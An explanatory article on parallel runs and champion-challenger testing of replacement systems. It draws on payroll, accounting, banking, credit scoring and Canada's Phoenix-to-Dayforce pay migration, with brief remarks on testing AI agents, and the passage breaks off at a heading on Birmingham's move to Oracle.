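# Parallel Running and Champion-Challenger Testing: Lessons for Putting AI Agents into Service

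## What parallel runs and champion-challenger tests are

Parallel running and champion-challenger testing are two ways for an organisation to try out a replacement before relying on it. The replacement may be a payroll package, a bank's ledger, a statistical model that scores loan applicants or, more recently, an AI agent that takes over part of an office's work. In a parallel run, the old and new systems process the same work for a time and staff compare the results. In a champion-challenger test, a firm compares a new model or decision rule (the challenger) with the one in use (the champion) by their later outcomes.

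Suppose a company that pays 2,000 people a month has bought new payroll software. In March, the payroll office enters the same hours, sick days and tax codes into the old and new software, pays everyone from the old, and compares the two sets of payslips. They match to the penny for 1,960 people and differ for 40. In 35 of those 40 cases, the difference involves a pension scheme that someone set up wrongly in the new software. The office corrects the scheme, traces the other five differences, and repeats the whole process in April before it switches.

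A card issuer may want to know whether a new model would choose better customers. It sends a random 5% of applications to the new model and leaves the rest with the old one. For months, nobody can tell which model is doing better. After a year, the issuer compares them by the missed payments and profit in each group.

### Four ways to change over a system

In the user's guide to its 1130 computer of the 1960s, IBM named three common methods of conversion: parallel operation, pilot operation and one-time cutover. Textbooks usually add phased change as a fourth.

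In a one-time cutover (also called a "big bang" or direct changeover), the firm stops the old system on a set date and starts the new one. This is the cheapest method, since nobody does any work twice and the two systems never have to exchange data. It is also the riskiest, because a fault that testing missed reaches every user on the same day, and a firm that can't return to the old system is stuck with a failed conversion. IBM advised doing as much work as possible before the date, for instance by building the new customer files early and checking them against control figures, totals that show whether anything is missing or wrong.

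A phased change moves groups of users or accounts one after another, or introduces the system one module at a time. A fault then affects only the people already moved. However, the firm has to maintain two systems for a long time and keep them consistent wherever they interact, as when a customer on the new system pays one who is still on the old. Project teams also like to move the simple accounts first, so a smooth first phase may be a poor guide to how the more difficult accounts will go at the end.

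People use "pilot" for two different things, so it helps to ask which one they mean. Often it means that one branch or department switches to the new system before the others. IBM used the word more narrowly, for a small parallel run in which the chosen department runs both systems and compares them. In both cases, the danger lies in the choice of department. IBM recommended one that was easy to observe and as self-contained as possible. That is sound advice for keeping the trial manageable, but a self-contained department is also the least likely to reveal problems where work passes between departments.

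As IBM describes parallel operation, staff enter the same transactions into both the old and new systems and compare the controls until a responsible executive is satisfied that the new results are accurate. This method takes the most labour. IBM also pointed out that it doubles the opportunities for error, and that the schedule must leave time for deciding "which system, if either, was right". Sometimes the comparison is difficult because the new system produces totals that nobody calculated before, or prints its reports in an order that prevents line-by-line checking.

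Firms have mixed these methods from the start. J. Lyons & Co., a London caterer, built LEO, usually counted as the first business computer. Mason (2004), in *The Legacy of LEO*, dates a pilot payroll for a limited set of bakeries to July 1953 and full operation to February 1954. Our Computer Heritage's *LEO I delivery list* (2024) dates a successful trial to 1 January 1953, but reports that Lyons was confident enough to give the machine the regular payroll only by December. On either dating, Lyons had a working computer payroll months before it depended on one. Most staff were paid weekly, so the clerks must have kept using the old method in the meantime. Lyons then limited the computer to paying 10,000 of its roughly 30,000 employees until it had a second machine as a backup.

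The LEO figures also show why companies don't want to run two systems for longer than necessary. An experienced clerk took eight minutes to work out one employee's pay, and the computer took a second and a half. For 10,000 employees, that comes to about 1,300 clerk-hours a week, compared with four hours of machine time. A company running both systems still has to pay for all the clerk-hours.

General Electric, which bought a UNIVAC computer in 1954 for payroll and other work, had a harder time. It underestimated how complex the computer would be to integrate, which made other potential customers nervous, according to the Computer History Museum's *Making UNIVAC a Business*. By 1964 duplicate running was such a common expense that IBM offered buyers of its new System/360 computers a special rental plan to reduce it.

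### Same cases or different cases

In a phased migration, both systems are switched on at once, but each customer's records are on only one of them. People often call this "running in parallel", but it is not a parallel run in the sense used here, because there is no second result to compare with the first. If a bank has moved 5% of its customers to a new core system, and that system calculates their overdraft interest wrongly, the bank will learn of the error only from a customer or a separate check.

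In a true parallel run, both systems process the same account, so the bank holds two interest figures for it. Asking to see both results for one customer on the same day distinguishes a parallel run from a phased migration. If only one result exists, the bank is migrating in phases, which may be a good way to limit damage but does not test the new system's results against the old system's.

### Where champion-challenger testing comes from

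Champion-challenger testing took shape in consumer lending, where early scoring tools could not show how policies a lender had never tried would perform. In the late 1950s Fair Isaac, the American company now called FICO, introduced the credit scorecard, which turned the facts on an application form into a score representing the odds of repayment. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of the scorecard, describes these early versions as custom models of a lender's past results. The original scorecard scored an account once, at application, and took in no feedback afterwards. Such a tool reproduces patterns already in the lender's files, so it cannot show whether a lower cut-off, a bigger credit limit or a gentler letter to people in arrears would have earned more.

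To find out how well new strategies work, a lender has to try them on some of its customers. TRIAD, a system for managing existing credit accounts that Fair Isaac launched in the mid-1980s, gave lenders a routine for doing this. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* describes the cycle: run the current strategy and one or more variants at the same time, compare them on measures such as profit or cost, promote a variant that shows clear gains, and begin again with new challengers. The trade calls this type of software an adaptive control system. *Fair Isaac upgrades Triad*, a company announcement on Finextra, claimed that TRIAD had more than 300 portfolio users in over 30 countries.

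It is less clear whether Fair Isaac invented the method. The journalist Stephen Baker, who visited the firm's laboratories, wrote only that Fair Isaac "fine-tuned" the technique in its work for banks, trying out hundreds of different offers (Baker, in *FICO*).

Lenders test several challengers at once mainly because results are slow. According to FICO's *Adaptive Control*, the full effect of a decision may take months or years to appear. If each test takes a year, a lender with five ideas would need five years to test them one after another, but only one year to test them side by side. However, each challenger then gets fewer customers, and FICO acknowledges that low-volume tests are more prone to bias unless the firm enlarges the sample or observes it for longer.

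### Silent scoring and the live split

In silent scoring, a challenger scores real loan applications and the lender stores the scores, but the champion alone decides who gets a loan, so the test doesn't change how any customer is treated. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in a credit-scoring system for small Malaysian businesses based on their bank statements. Challengers are periodically retrained on the latest data and evaluated alongside the champion. When one consistently does better, the system alerts bank officers, who review the results and promote it.

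Silent scoring cannot show whether the challenger would have made the lender money by accepting applicants whom the champion turned down. Those applicants get no loan, so nobody learns whether they would have repaid.

A live split fills part of the gap by giving the challenger a share of real cases to decide. Taylor, in *How to Get Started with Adaptive Control*, specifies a small percentage, picked at random. FICO puts the usual share below 10%, so that a bad challenger does limited harm and the firm can stop it easily. Random selection also matters because branch managers, if they picked the cases, might send the challenger their safest customers, and a year later the lender could not tell whether the results were due to the model or the customers. The same design works for decisions other than lending. Experian's *Champion/Challenger collections strategy testing* (2009) applies it to how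 lenders collect overdue debts, testing a change on a sample segment before extending it to the whole portfolio.

Statistically, a live champion-challenger test is a randomised experiment with an uneven split, chosen because a bad loan costs more than a poor design choice on a website. FICO distinguishes champion-challenger testing from the A/B tests that websites run because an A/B test usually splits traffic evenly and has only two variants. The difference is smaller than this suggests, since web firms also test more than two variants.

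Some lenders use the term champion-challenger for a comparison run entirely on past data. *PDx* (2025), a system for forecasting credit risk in digital lending, gives the current champion and all the challengers the same test each month, using recent loans from a later period than those used to train the models. The best performer goes into service for the following month. This method is quick because the outcomes are already known. It is a form of replay, which means running past work through a new system. FICO treats such simulation as a preliminary step for deciding whether a strategy deserves a live test.

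### Agreement and outcome

The arrangements described so far differ in whether both systems handle the same cases and in what counts as success. These two differences are easy to confuse.

| Arrangement | Do both handle the same cases? | Whose result takes effect? | What is the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | Yes | Normally the old system's | Whether the two results agree, and why not |
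| Phased migration | No | Each system's, for its own group | No case-by-case test |
| Replay | Yes, on past work | The incumbent's already has | Agreement, or outcomes already known |
| Silent scoring | Yes | The champion's | Later outcomes, where the champion's decision allows one |
| Live split | No | Each model's, for its own share | Later outcomes in two random groups |

Payroll suits a test of agreement because the right answer can be checked on the day. The contract, the timesheet and the tax tables determine what an employee should get, so if two systems differ, a clerk can work out the sum by hand. The test uses the old system's figure as a stand-in for the right answer. That figure is usually good, but the old system may have been underpaying the night shift for years. A new system that repeats the mistake would then pass the comparison, and one that pays correctly would show up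 as a discrepancy, which is why IBM included the words "if either".

A lender can't check an estimate of default risk on the day it is made. If one model estimates an applicant's chance of default at 4% and another at 7%, even the applicant's eventual repayment won't show which is correct, since someone with a 7% chance of default still has a 93% chance of repaying. The lender has to wait until the end of what credit analysts call the outcome window, perhaps 12 months for a loan default, and then compare outcomes across a large number of loans.

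So the same amount of disagreement can mean opposite things. If a new payroll system differs from its predecessor on 4% of payslips, the office has a list of faults to track down. If a new credit model differs from the champion on 4% of decisions, it can do better or worse than the champion only on those decisions. A model that never differed would pass any parallel run, but the lender would have no reason to install it unless it was cheaper or easier to maintain.

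An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. An agent that handles supplier invoices might read an invoice, look up the purchase order, enter the amount in the ledger and email the supplier about a missing line. A firm that replaces clerks or older software with such an agent faces both kinds of question in the same task. The invoice total, the tax and the supplier's bank account have right answers, so the firm can check the agent's entries against those its clerks made for the same invoices. Whether to query a doubtful charge or pay it to keep a good supplier happy is more like a lending decision. Two experienced clerks might disagree, so a mismatch between the agent and either clerk is weak evidence that the agent was wrong. The firm will learn who judged better only after the supplier refunds the charge, justifies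 it or stops answering.

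## Setting up a parallel run for payroll, accounts or banking

A payroll office can learn from a mismatch between two payslips only if it knows that both systems used the same data. If the old software has this month's salaries and the new software has last month's, staff will spend days investigating differences that neither program caused. Most of the set-up work goes into preventing this. The steps are clearest in payroll, because it runs on a fixed cycle and ends with one payslip per person.

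### Preparing a payroll run

The office first chooses which pay periods and employees to include. *Running a parallel test*, a help page from the software vendor DaySmart, has a checklist that covers whether to run one pay cycle or several, whether to include both hourly and salaried staff, and whether to test the whole workforce or a sample from different tax states, pay frequencies and work sites. A random sample is a poor way to save effort because it can easily miss rare cases. If six of a company's 2,000 employees are on parental leave, a random 5% sample has about a 73% chance of missing all six. It usually makes sense to include everyone, since the computer takes hardly any longer to calculate pay for 2,000 people than for 100. An office that can't investigate so many results can choose its sample by type of case, such as a new starter, a leaver, someone with two jobs or someone repaying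 a loan out of wages.

The choice of month also matters, because an ordinary month won't include the annual pay rise or the year-end tax forms. If the test starts partway through a tax year, the office may also have to load each employee's pay and tax for the year so far. Where tax depends on cumulative earnings, software without those totals would tax an August salary as if the employee had earned nothing earlier in the tax year.

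The office then copies the master data into the new system. This is each employee's standing information, such as salary, tax code, pension scheme and bank account. If the old system has one code for all night work and the new one has separate codes for weekdays and weekends, somebody has to decide which employees get which. DaySmart tells customers to check that the codes correspond, confirm everyone's bank details, and apply any changes still pending from the old system before the test begins. Canada's federal government, which is replacing its pay system, practised the transfer on mock data in 2024–25 to check for losses and errors, according to its *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*.

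The office can't freeze a working payroll's master data during the comparison, because people keep changing jobs, moving house and leaving. The next best option is to take a snapshot at a fixed moment and log every later change, so that staff either make each change in both systems or hold it back from both.

Both systems also need the same hours, overtime, sick days and bonuses for the period. It is safest to collect these once and send the same file to both. Comparing counts and totals then shows whether everything arrived. If the old system received 2,000 timesheets with 310,000 hours and the new one received 1,998 with 309,690, there is no point comparing pay until someone finds the two missing timesheets.

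Before the first run, the office must make sure that the new system can't pay people, email payslips or file returns with the tax authority. Recovering a second salary from 2,000 employees would take months. To prevent payments, the office can keep the real bank account numbers and cut the connection to the bank. This teaches it more than using dummy numbers, which would leave the real ones untested. It can then compare the payment file that the new system would have sent with the one that the old system sent. The office should first test the block on a few invented employees.

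Finally, staff extract the results by employee and by pay element (each separate line of earnings or deductions), because only a comparison at that level will show the cause of an error. Company totals are a useful first check, but errors can cancel out. If one employee gets £50 too much and another £50 too little, the total is still right. The same can happen within a payslip. Suppose the new system treats a £150 night allowance as overtime. Gross pay is unchanged, but if the pension scheme counts allowances and not overtime, a 5% contribution will be £7.50 short every month.

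It is common to compare both individual employees' records and summary totals. *Payroll Comparison*, Dayforce's instructions for its testing tool, includes an audit of employee data, a separate test for each pay group and a step that generates company totals. When Canadian officials checked pay after an earlier database migration, they used "variance" for a mismatch in one employee's pay and "difference" only for a mismatch in the summary totals, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Final Assurance Report Audit of Payroll Validation*. Agreeing on such terms in advance avoids confusion, because "12 differences" could otherwise mean 12 people or 12 lines in a summary that covers thousands of people.

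### Past work or current work

An office can replay months it has already paid, using the new system, or it can run both systems on the current month. Replay takes less effort because the inputs and old results are already on file and there is no payday to meet. A team can get through a year of payrolls in a few weeks, or pick out the difficult months. After correcting a fault, it can run the same month again to check whether the difference between the old and new results has gone.

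The hard part is reconstructing past records. To replay March's payroll, the team needs the salaries, tax codes and pay rules as they stood in March. If it loads today's records, an employee promoted in May will get the higher salary two months early, and the comparison will show a fault that doesn't exist. Back pay causes a similar problem because a March payslip may include a correction for January that the new system can't calculate without January's records.

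Replay also relies on inputs that people have already corrected. By the time the office closes the March payroll, somebody has chased the missing timesheets and queried the manager who entered 80 hours of overtime instead of 8. The replay can show that the calculations are right, but not whether managers will find the new approval screen, whether the file from the time clocks will arrive by Tuesday, or whether the run will finish before the bank's deadline.

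Running both systems on current work does test these things, but it takes considerable staff time. If the office enters 600 changes a month at five minutes each, entering them all a second time takes another 50 hours just before payday, when the staff are busiest.

Double entry also creates errors, as IBM warned its customers in the 1960s. If staff mistype 1% of changes in each system, 600 changes a month will produce about six errors in the old system and another six in the new one. Staff then have to investigate about 12 mismatches a month that neither program caused. The error rate may well rise during a test, because people are working longer hours, the two systems require the same facts in a different order, and someone who corrects a mistake in one system can easily forget to correct it in the other. Staff may also take less care with the system that isn't used to pay anyone.

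Sending one set of inputs to both systems avoids most of the extra typing and errors that come from entering data twice, but then nobody tries out the new entry screens. A reasonable compromise is to replay past months until the calculations are right, then run current months from a shared feed while a small group of staff enters its own cases through the new screens. This limits the extra typing and errors to that group.

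### Following the accounts through a month-end close

Accounting software is harder to test than payroll software because its results depend on one another. A payslip is finished once the office has calculated it, but an invoice also affects the supplier's balance, the tax return, the value of stock and the month's profit. Large companies do this work in an ERP (enterprise resource planning) system, which links purchasing, stock, sales and the general ledger. A new ERP system can record every invoice correctly in the first three weeks of June and still produce the wrong profit for June.

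The errors come to light at the month-end close, when accountants turn the month's entries into finished accounts. They add costs that have not yet been billed, such as electricity, write down the value of equipment, convert foreign balances at the latest exchange rate, and carry the balances into the next month. If a company paid £12,000 for a year's insurance, the close should charge £1,000 of it to June. Testing individual invoices would not show whether the new system does this, so a parallel run has to continue through at least one full close. Staff must also use the same estimates in both systems, or they will end up comparing the estimates instead of the systems.

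The team first loads the opening balance of every ledger account into the new system. It also loads each unpaid invoice separately, because a customer's payment in June has to be matched with a particular invoice from May. At the end of the run, the team compares the two systems account by account. Companies often redesign their list of accounts when they change software, so the balances of three old travel accounts may have to add up to the balance of one new account.

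Even the order in which two systems process transactions can make their results differ. Suppose a warehouse holds 100 units that cost £10 each, receives 100 more at £12, and ships 50 on the same day. Under average costing, the shipment costs £500 if a system records it before the delivery and £550 if it records it afterwards. The two systems' accounts can therefore differ by £50 even though both followed the rule.

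An ERP system also directs physical work. It issues purchase orders and picking lists, and warehouse staff can pick each box only once. During the parallel run, the old system therefore issues the instructions and the new one records what happened. The new system's own decisions, such as when to reorder a part, go untested unless someone compares its suggestions with the orders the old system placed.

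### Why banks rarely duplicate everything

A core-banking ledger, the system that holds customers' balances and records every movement of money, constantly exchanges messages with other organisations. When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank needs a single yes or no within seconds. If a customer sends £500 to a friend, only one of the two systems should send the instruction, because if both did, the friend would receive £1,000.

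Stopping the new ledger from sending payments prevents the double payment, but the new ledger then doesn't receive the replies. If the friend's bank rejects the transfer, its message will include the old ledger's reference number. If the new ledger gave the payment a different number, it can't match the rejection to the payment. Engineers can copy the messages across and translate the reference numbers, but they would have to do this around the clock for cards, direct debits, cash machines and international payments. Few banks would find this worthwhile, so banks test the parts separately.

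In a batch comparison, the bank takes the transactions that the old ledger posted during the day, loads them into the new one overnight, and compares every account's balance, interest and fees. This is a true parallel run of the calculations, and it can cover millions of accounts. However, the batch includes only payments that the old ledger allowed, so the comparison won't reveal whether the new one would have refused a withdrawal because it applied the wrong overdraft limit.

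Rehearsals test the move to the new system. The team extracts all the accounts, converts them, loads them and checks the totals, timing each step. A bank that plans to close its services for 48 hours needs to know beforehand if the move will take 60. A rehearsal on a tenth of the accounts can't show how long the full move will take, because some steps may slow down sharply at full volume.

To test the new system with live traffic, a bank can move a few hundred of its employees' own accounts onto it, with real salaries, cards and bills. This is a small phased migration, not a parallel run. It tests the real outside connections, and the customers will report a declined card straight to the project team. But employees' accounts are unlikely to cover less common cases, such as a farm's overdraft, a dead relative's estate or a savings product that the bank stopped selling decades ago.

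### Canada's tests of Dayforce against Phoenix

Canada's federal government has to make these choices on a large scale. In 2024–25 its pay system, Phoenix, paid about $38 billion to more than 430,000 current and former public servants, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). In May 2025 the government confirmed it would replace Phoenix and more than 30 separate personnel systems with Dayforce, a commercial product that handles pay and personnel records.

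The Government of Canada's *Next Generation Human Resources and Pay Final Findings Report* concluded from an earlier trial comparing the two systems that Dayforce had behaved as expected and that the differences were "explainable". This is a weak test, because a difference caused by a fault in the new software is also explainable. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Final advisory report*, an internal review of a later feasibility project, considered the project's findings a valuable basis for planning but acknowledged that limitations had prevented a full assessment of every condition.

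For the current tests, the project team began loading real employee records in September 2025. It loaded 96% of those of Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that runs federal pay, and 98% of those of Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency. Cycle 1 of the parallel tests began on 21 November 2025 and was meant to set up the testing process, confirm that the data was ready, and compare gross and net pay in Dayforce and Phoenix for the same employees and pay periods. The team planned cycle 2 for 20 April to 30 June 2026, with more employees and more complex testing. These details come from the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025), a quarterly progress report.

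Cycle 1 could show little about whether Dayforce was ready for service, because the technical build was only about half complete in October 2025. Comparing gross and net pay is also a coarse check. A misfiled allowance can leave gross pay unchanged and move net pay by a few dollars, and the team would then have to check individual pay elements to find the cause.

The government has said more about dates than about results. In the progress report, it promised cycle 1 results by 31 March 2026, but the report's only finding is that testing "helped confirm" that Dayforce calculates pay correctly. The report doesn't give the number of employees compared or the share whose pay matched. In Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Progress update session, March 2026* (2026), Alex Benay, then the official in charge, promised to publish the accuracy of every test pay run. His departure from the project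 became public later that month, as Lord (2026) reported in *Key figure in Phoenix public service pay transition says he's leaving*. The department's August 2026 answers to employees' questions, in *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, still contain no figures from either cycle, so nobody outside the project can judge how closely the two systems agree.

According to the same answers, testing with real employee data began in June 2026. That date probably refers to the start of enterprise testing, a broader stage that officials had scheduled for that summer, which would explain why comparisons had already taken place the previous November. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing, lists the small Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission as the first to switch, followed by Public Services and Procurement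 Canada and Shared Services Canada. The department aims to move all three in 2027.

The largest comparison is still to come. Kim Steele, the project's chief technology officer, told members of parliament in May 2026 that the government would run pay for all 400,000-plus employees in both systems and compare the results. Steele called parallel pay runs "the big difference" from the launch of Phoenix in 2016, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2026). Before any organisation switches, its managers and the project team must both confirm that they are ready. One condition for switching is accurate payroll results, but in March 2026 the team had not yet settled all the criteria for a good result.

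### The backlog and the cost of two systems

Even a perfect match between Dayforce and Phoenix would not reveal errors in the data copied from one to the other. Suppose an employee was promoted in June but nobody has processed the paperwork. Phoenix pays the old salary, and the project team copies that salary into Dayforce. Both systems calculate correctly from the outdated salary, so the comparison shows no difference.

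In March 2026 the Office of the Auditor General of Canada reported that cases like this could carry existing errors into Dayforce. On 30 September 2025 the backlog was more than 233,000 pay transactions, affecting over 133,000 employees, and two-thirds of the transactions were more than a year old. The auditors also cited an earlier finding that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay (extra pay for temporarily doing a more senior job) during 2024–25. In the transactions they had examined, roughly two-thirds of the errors came from data entry and one-third from delays. A parallel run is poor at catching either kind of error because both systems receive the same wrong or incomplete information.

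The department aims to clear each organisation's backlog before that organisation moves. Between April and September 2025, it cut Shared Services Canada's backlog by 61%, to 1,745 transactions, and its own by 44%, to 13,464. The backlog for everyone else fell by only 21%, to about 218,000. The auditors found that the department had not fully assessed how putting the first group ahead would affect those at the back of the queue. By the department's count, about 88,000 cases were more than a year old by May 2026, and officials hoped to clear them by March 2027.

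In January 2026 the department brought forward the date for moving the last organisation, from 2034 to 31 March 2031, partly to limit the cost and complexity of running two pay systems. Most of that cost comes from the phased migration rather than the parallel runs, because some departments would have stayed on Phoenix for years after others had left.

There is no total yet for the cost of running both systems. Arianne Reza, the department's deputy minister, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that the money goes on personnel, IT expertise and monitoring, and that the department was still working out the amount. For a rough sense of scale, the Government of Canada spent about $786 million on current pay operations in 2025–26, including $252.5 million on pay software and IT support. It spent another $255.4 million on testing Dayforce. Much of the $786 million pays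 for staff whose work would continue under either system, such as the advisers who process promotions and parental leave. The $252.5 million is therefore a better guide to what the government might save by switching Phoenix off, although some of it supports the personnel systems.

The auditors warned that the shorter schedule could leave less time to test and stabilise Dayforce, clear the backlog and train staff. Reza replied that the department had not eliminated any testing and would run several kinds of test at the same time instead of one after another. This saves months, but a fault that one team finds may force the others to repeat work. The audit's overall conclusion about the project was favourable, but it can't settle this disagreement because the auditors did not examine the new system's testing or development. Reza also told the committee that the department would extend the transition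 if the risks proved too great, which would mean paying for both systems for longer.

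## Explaining the differences between old and new results

Once both systems have processed the same work, staff have to explain every difference between the results, which accountants call reconciliation. They match the two sets of records, list the differences, trace each one to a cause, correct what they can, and run everything again. Owen McGivney, a payroll consultant writing for Mastering SAP, says this can happen many times a day in a payroll test, so the comparison should take minutes rather than hours.

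### Matching, comparing and running again

The team first matches each line in the old results to the corresponding line in the new ones. A new payroll system often gives employees new numbers, so the team needs a table that links each old number to its replacement. It needs another table for pay codes, because one old pension code may have become three codes for three schemes. The team must then add up the three new amounts before comparing them with the old one. Plus and minus signs can also create false differences. If one system stores an £80 deduction as 80 and the other as −80, a spreadsheet will show a difference of £160.

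The team then lists everyone who appears in only one set of results. Equal headcounts don't show that both sets contain the same people. Two files of 10,000 employees could have 9,997 in common and three in each that are missing from the other. Someone missing from the new file may go unpaid after cutover, or may have left in January and still be getting paid by the old system. Oracle's *Parallel Test Checklist*, written for customers of its PeopleSoft payroll software, includes a report of employees whom the payroll run did not process. A separate list is safer than a spreadsheet formula that skips people it can't find or treats their pay as zero.

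For everyone else, the team subtracts one result from the other. Comparing pay in the order the software calculates it saves time. *Demystifying SAP payroll parallel testing*, a guide by Das from the consultancy Deloitte, recommends starting with gross pay, then deductions taken before tax, then tax, then other deductions. If the new system misses £100 of overtime, then gross pay, pension, tax and net pay may all be wrong, and someone who starts with tax could spend an afternoon checking a tax rule that works.

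After correcting a fault, the team runs the payroll again for everyone, including employees whose results already matched. Suppose 150 employees have the wrong night allowance. A technician changes the rule and all 150 now match, but the change also makes the pay wrong for 40 day workers. In a payroll of 10,000 with 600 differences, the match rate still rises from 94% to 95.1%, despite the new errors. To find them, the team has to compare each run with the previous one and list every employee who no longer matches. Oracle tells customers to repeat every audit procedure after every test run for much the same reason. Making one correction at a time also helps, since a team that changes twelve rules at once won't know which one caused the day workers' errors.

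### What a tolerance can hide

A tolerance is the largest difference that the office has agreed in advance to leave unexplained. Some tolerance is sensible because two correct programs may round differently. One may round each day's pay to the nearest penny, while the other rounds only the monthly total. McGivney's comparison spreadsheet colours an exact match green, a one-penny difference yellow, a difference within a 21p target light blue, and anything above £1 red.

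However, a tolerance set per person can hide a small error that affects thousands of people. Suppose the new system takes 20p too much in pension contributions from 8,000 employees every month. Under a 21p tolerance, every payslip passes, but together the employees lose £1,600 a month, or £19,200 a year.

An office can catch this by adding up the differences that fell within the tolerance, keeping their plus and minus signs. Ordinary rounding differences go in both directions and largely cancel out. If each of 10,000 payslips is equally likely to be a penny too high, a penny too low or exactly right, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of 10,000 × 2/3, or about 82p, so the total will usually be within about £1.60 of zero. If the new system rounds every payslip down by a penny, the total will be minus £100. An office can set one tolerance for each person and another for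 the total of each pay element, so that a consistent error shows up in the second check even when it passes the first.

Some information should have no tolerance at all. A bank account number with one wrong digit sends the whole salary to a stranger.

Comparing only totals can hide large errors, because they can cancel out. Suppose someone swaps Priya's and Tom's employee numbers in the table that links old payroll records to new ones. Priya earned £300 in overtime and Tom earned none, but the new system pays the £300 to Tom. The company's overtime total is still correct, and so is the department's if they work in the same one. If the payroll office also adds up the differences for each employee, ignoring plus and minus signs, it gets £600 instead of zero.

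### Sorting the differences by cause

In an invented example, a company with 10,000 employees finds that its old and new payroll systems agree on 9,400 payslips and differ on 600. For simplicity, each difference has only one cause, although a difference on a real payslip may have several.

| Cause | What has happened | How the team confirms it | Payslips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong migrated data | The new system holds a wrong fact, such as last year's salary | The difference disappears when staff correct the record | 280 |
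| Wrong configuration | Someone set up a rule wrongly in the new system | The difference disappears when staff correct the rule | 150 |
| Error in the old system | The old system has been paying the wrong amount | Staff work out the pay from the contract | 90 |
| Timing | The systems put the same item in different periods | An equal and opposite difference appears in a later period | 50 |
| Intended rule change | The company has decided to pay differently from now on | The difference equals an amount that staff predicted before the run | 0 |
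| Unexplained | Nobody has found the cause | No test is possible yet | 30 |

An explanation for a difference is more convincing if it could have been proved wrong. If the old system paid Saturday's overtime in March and the new one will pay it in April, the new system's total should be £90 lower in March and £90 higher in April. If the April total is not £90 higher, timing was not the cause. Intended rule changes should be tested in the same way, with staff writing down before the run which employees each change will affect and by how much. Otherwise, staff may attribute any awkward difference to a rule change, because that is the only explanation that requires no further work.

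The number of differences is also a poor measure of the number of faults. A single wrong pension code could account for 240 of the 280 data differences, and one correction would remove all 240. The other 40 might be separate typing mistakes that take far longer to fix.

After the team corrects the data and configuration, 430 differences disappear and the match rate rises to 98.3%. Once the timing differences have evened out, it reaches 98.8%. The 90 payslips that were wrong in the old system should still differ. If they start to match even though nobody has corrected the old system, somebody has probably copied its mistake into the new one.

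### Why 30 unexplained differences matter more than a 94% match rate

The match rate measures how often the two systems agreed on one month's work, not whether the team understands the differences. In the example, the company knows what happened on 570 of the 600 payslips and what to do about each, but it doesn't know whether the other 30 are harmless. A company with a 94% match rate and every difference explained is in a better position than one with a 99% match rate and 100 differences that nobody can explain.

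An unexplained fault may also affect many more people than a single month's results show. Suppose the team finds that all 30 employees whose payslips differ started or left partway through the month. The new system pays them by calendar days and the old one by working days. Someone on £3,000 a month who joins with 14 of 31 calendar days left, and 10 of 21 working days, gets £1,354.84 from the new system and £1,428.57 from the old. If 30 different people start or leave each month, the fault will affect 360 people in a year. The 9,400 matching payslips could not have revealed it, because none belonged to anyone who started or left that month.

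To find a cause like this, the team looks for something the 30 people have in common, such as a work site, a contract type or a recent change of hours. The size of the differences can also help. If every difference is exactly one-twelfth of an annual allowance, one system is probably paying the allowance monthly and the other isn't.

Das sorts results differently, into exact matches, known differences, acceptable differences and unacceptable ones. These labels describe what the team will do about a result, not what caused it, so a team under pressure could call a difference acceptable without understanding it. Das guards against this by requiring staff to document known and acceptable differences and get them signed off. The guide also lets a test cycle finish with unacceptable differences open if there is a clear plan to resolve them. That is reasonable for an early cycle but would be risky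 in the last one before cutover.

With an AI agent, even a successful rerun is weaker evidence, because the agent may handle the same case differently the next time.

### When the old system is wrong

Das lists the belief that the old payroll is always right as a misconception about parallel testing, and says a 100% match is not the objective. In the invented company, the new system would have to reproduce all 90 of the old one's mistakes to match it perfectly.

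Old systems can be wrong on a much larger scale than this. About a fifth of pays in Queensland's old health payroll needed correction. Lepone (2026) reported in *Bradford homeowners could see over £10m repaid due to 'historic error'* that Bradford Council, in northern England, may have to repay more than £10 million because of a procedural error linked to a council tax policy set in 2018.

Finding an old error creates work that the project didn't plan for. If the 90 employees were each underpaid by £12 a month for four years, the company owes them £51,840. It may also have to correct pension contributions and tax. A project manager with a deadline might prefer to reproduce the error in the new system, which raises the match rate and postpones any argument about the error. It is reasonable to change one thing at a time, because employees whose pay changes on the day of the switch will blame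 the new software. Correcting the old system first is a better way to do this. Both systems then pay the right amount, and any remaining difference needs a separate explanation.

### Checking both systems against a third reference

When two systems disagree, an independent third answer can show which is right. For payroll, this is usually a hand calculation from the contract, the timesheet and the tax tables. The person doing it should not see either system's answer, because it is easy to stop checking once the result matches one of them. They should also avoid the old system's manual, which may well repeat any mistakes its programmers made, such as misreading the overtime agreement.

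For the employees who joined mid-month, the correct result depends on the contract. If it specifies pay by working days, the new system is wrong. If it specifies calendar days, the old system has been overpaying new starters. If it specifies neither, the company has to choose a rule before anyone can configure the software. Sometimes the written policy itself is wrong, and the company has to check the results against the law instead.

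The third reference is also the only way to find errors on which both systems agree. In the invented company, nobody has yet examined the 9,400 matching payslips, and some may be wrong in both systems because the new one received a copy of the old one's data. Checking them all by hand would take too long, but staff can check a random sample. If they check 300 and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the matching payslips are wrong. But 1% would be 94 people, so it makes sense to check extra payslips from the groups with the most complicated pay.

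For accounts, the natural third reference is the bank statement, because the bank keeps it independently. Suppose a ledger shows £500,000 in the bank and the statement shows £512,000. The company has written £15,000 of cheques that nobody has cashed yet, so the bank's figure is higher by that amount. It has also recorded a £3,000 deposit that the bank has not yet credited, which lowers the bank's figure. Together, these two items explain the £12,000 difference. If they explained only £11,000, there would be a £1,000 error somewhere.

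A bank statement shows how much money moved and when, but not always what it was for. When a resident pays a council £1,200, someone still has to match the payment to that resident's tax bill. If they credit the wrong resident, the cash total will still be right, but the council will send a reminder to someone who has already paid.

### Birmingham's move to Oracle

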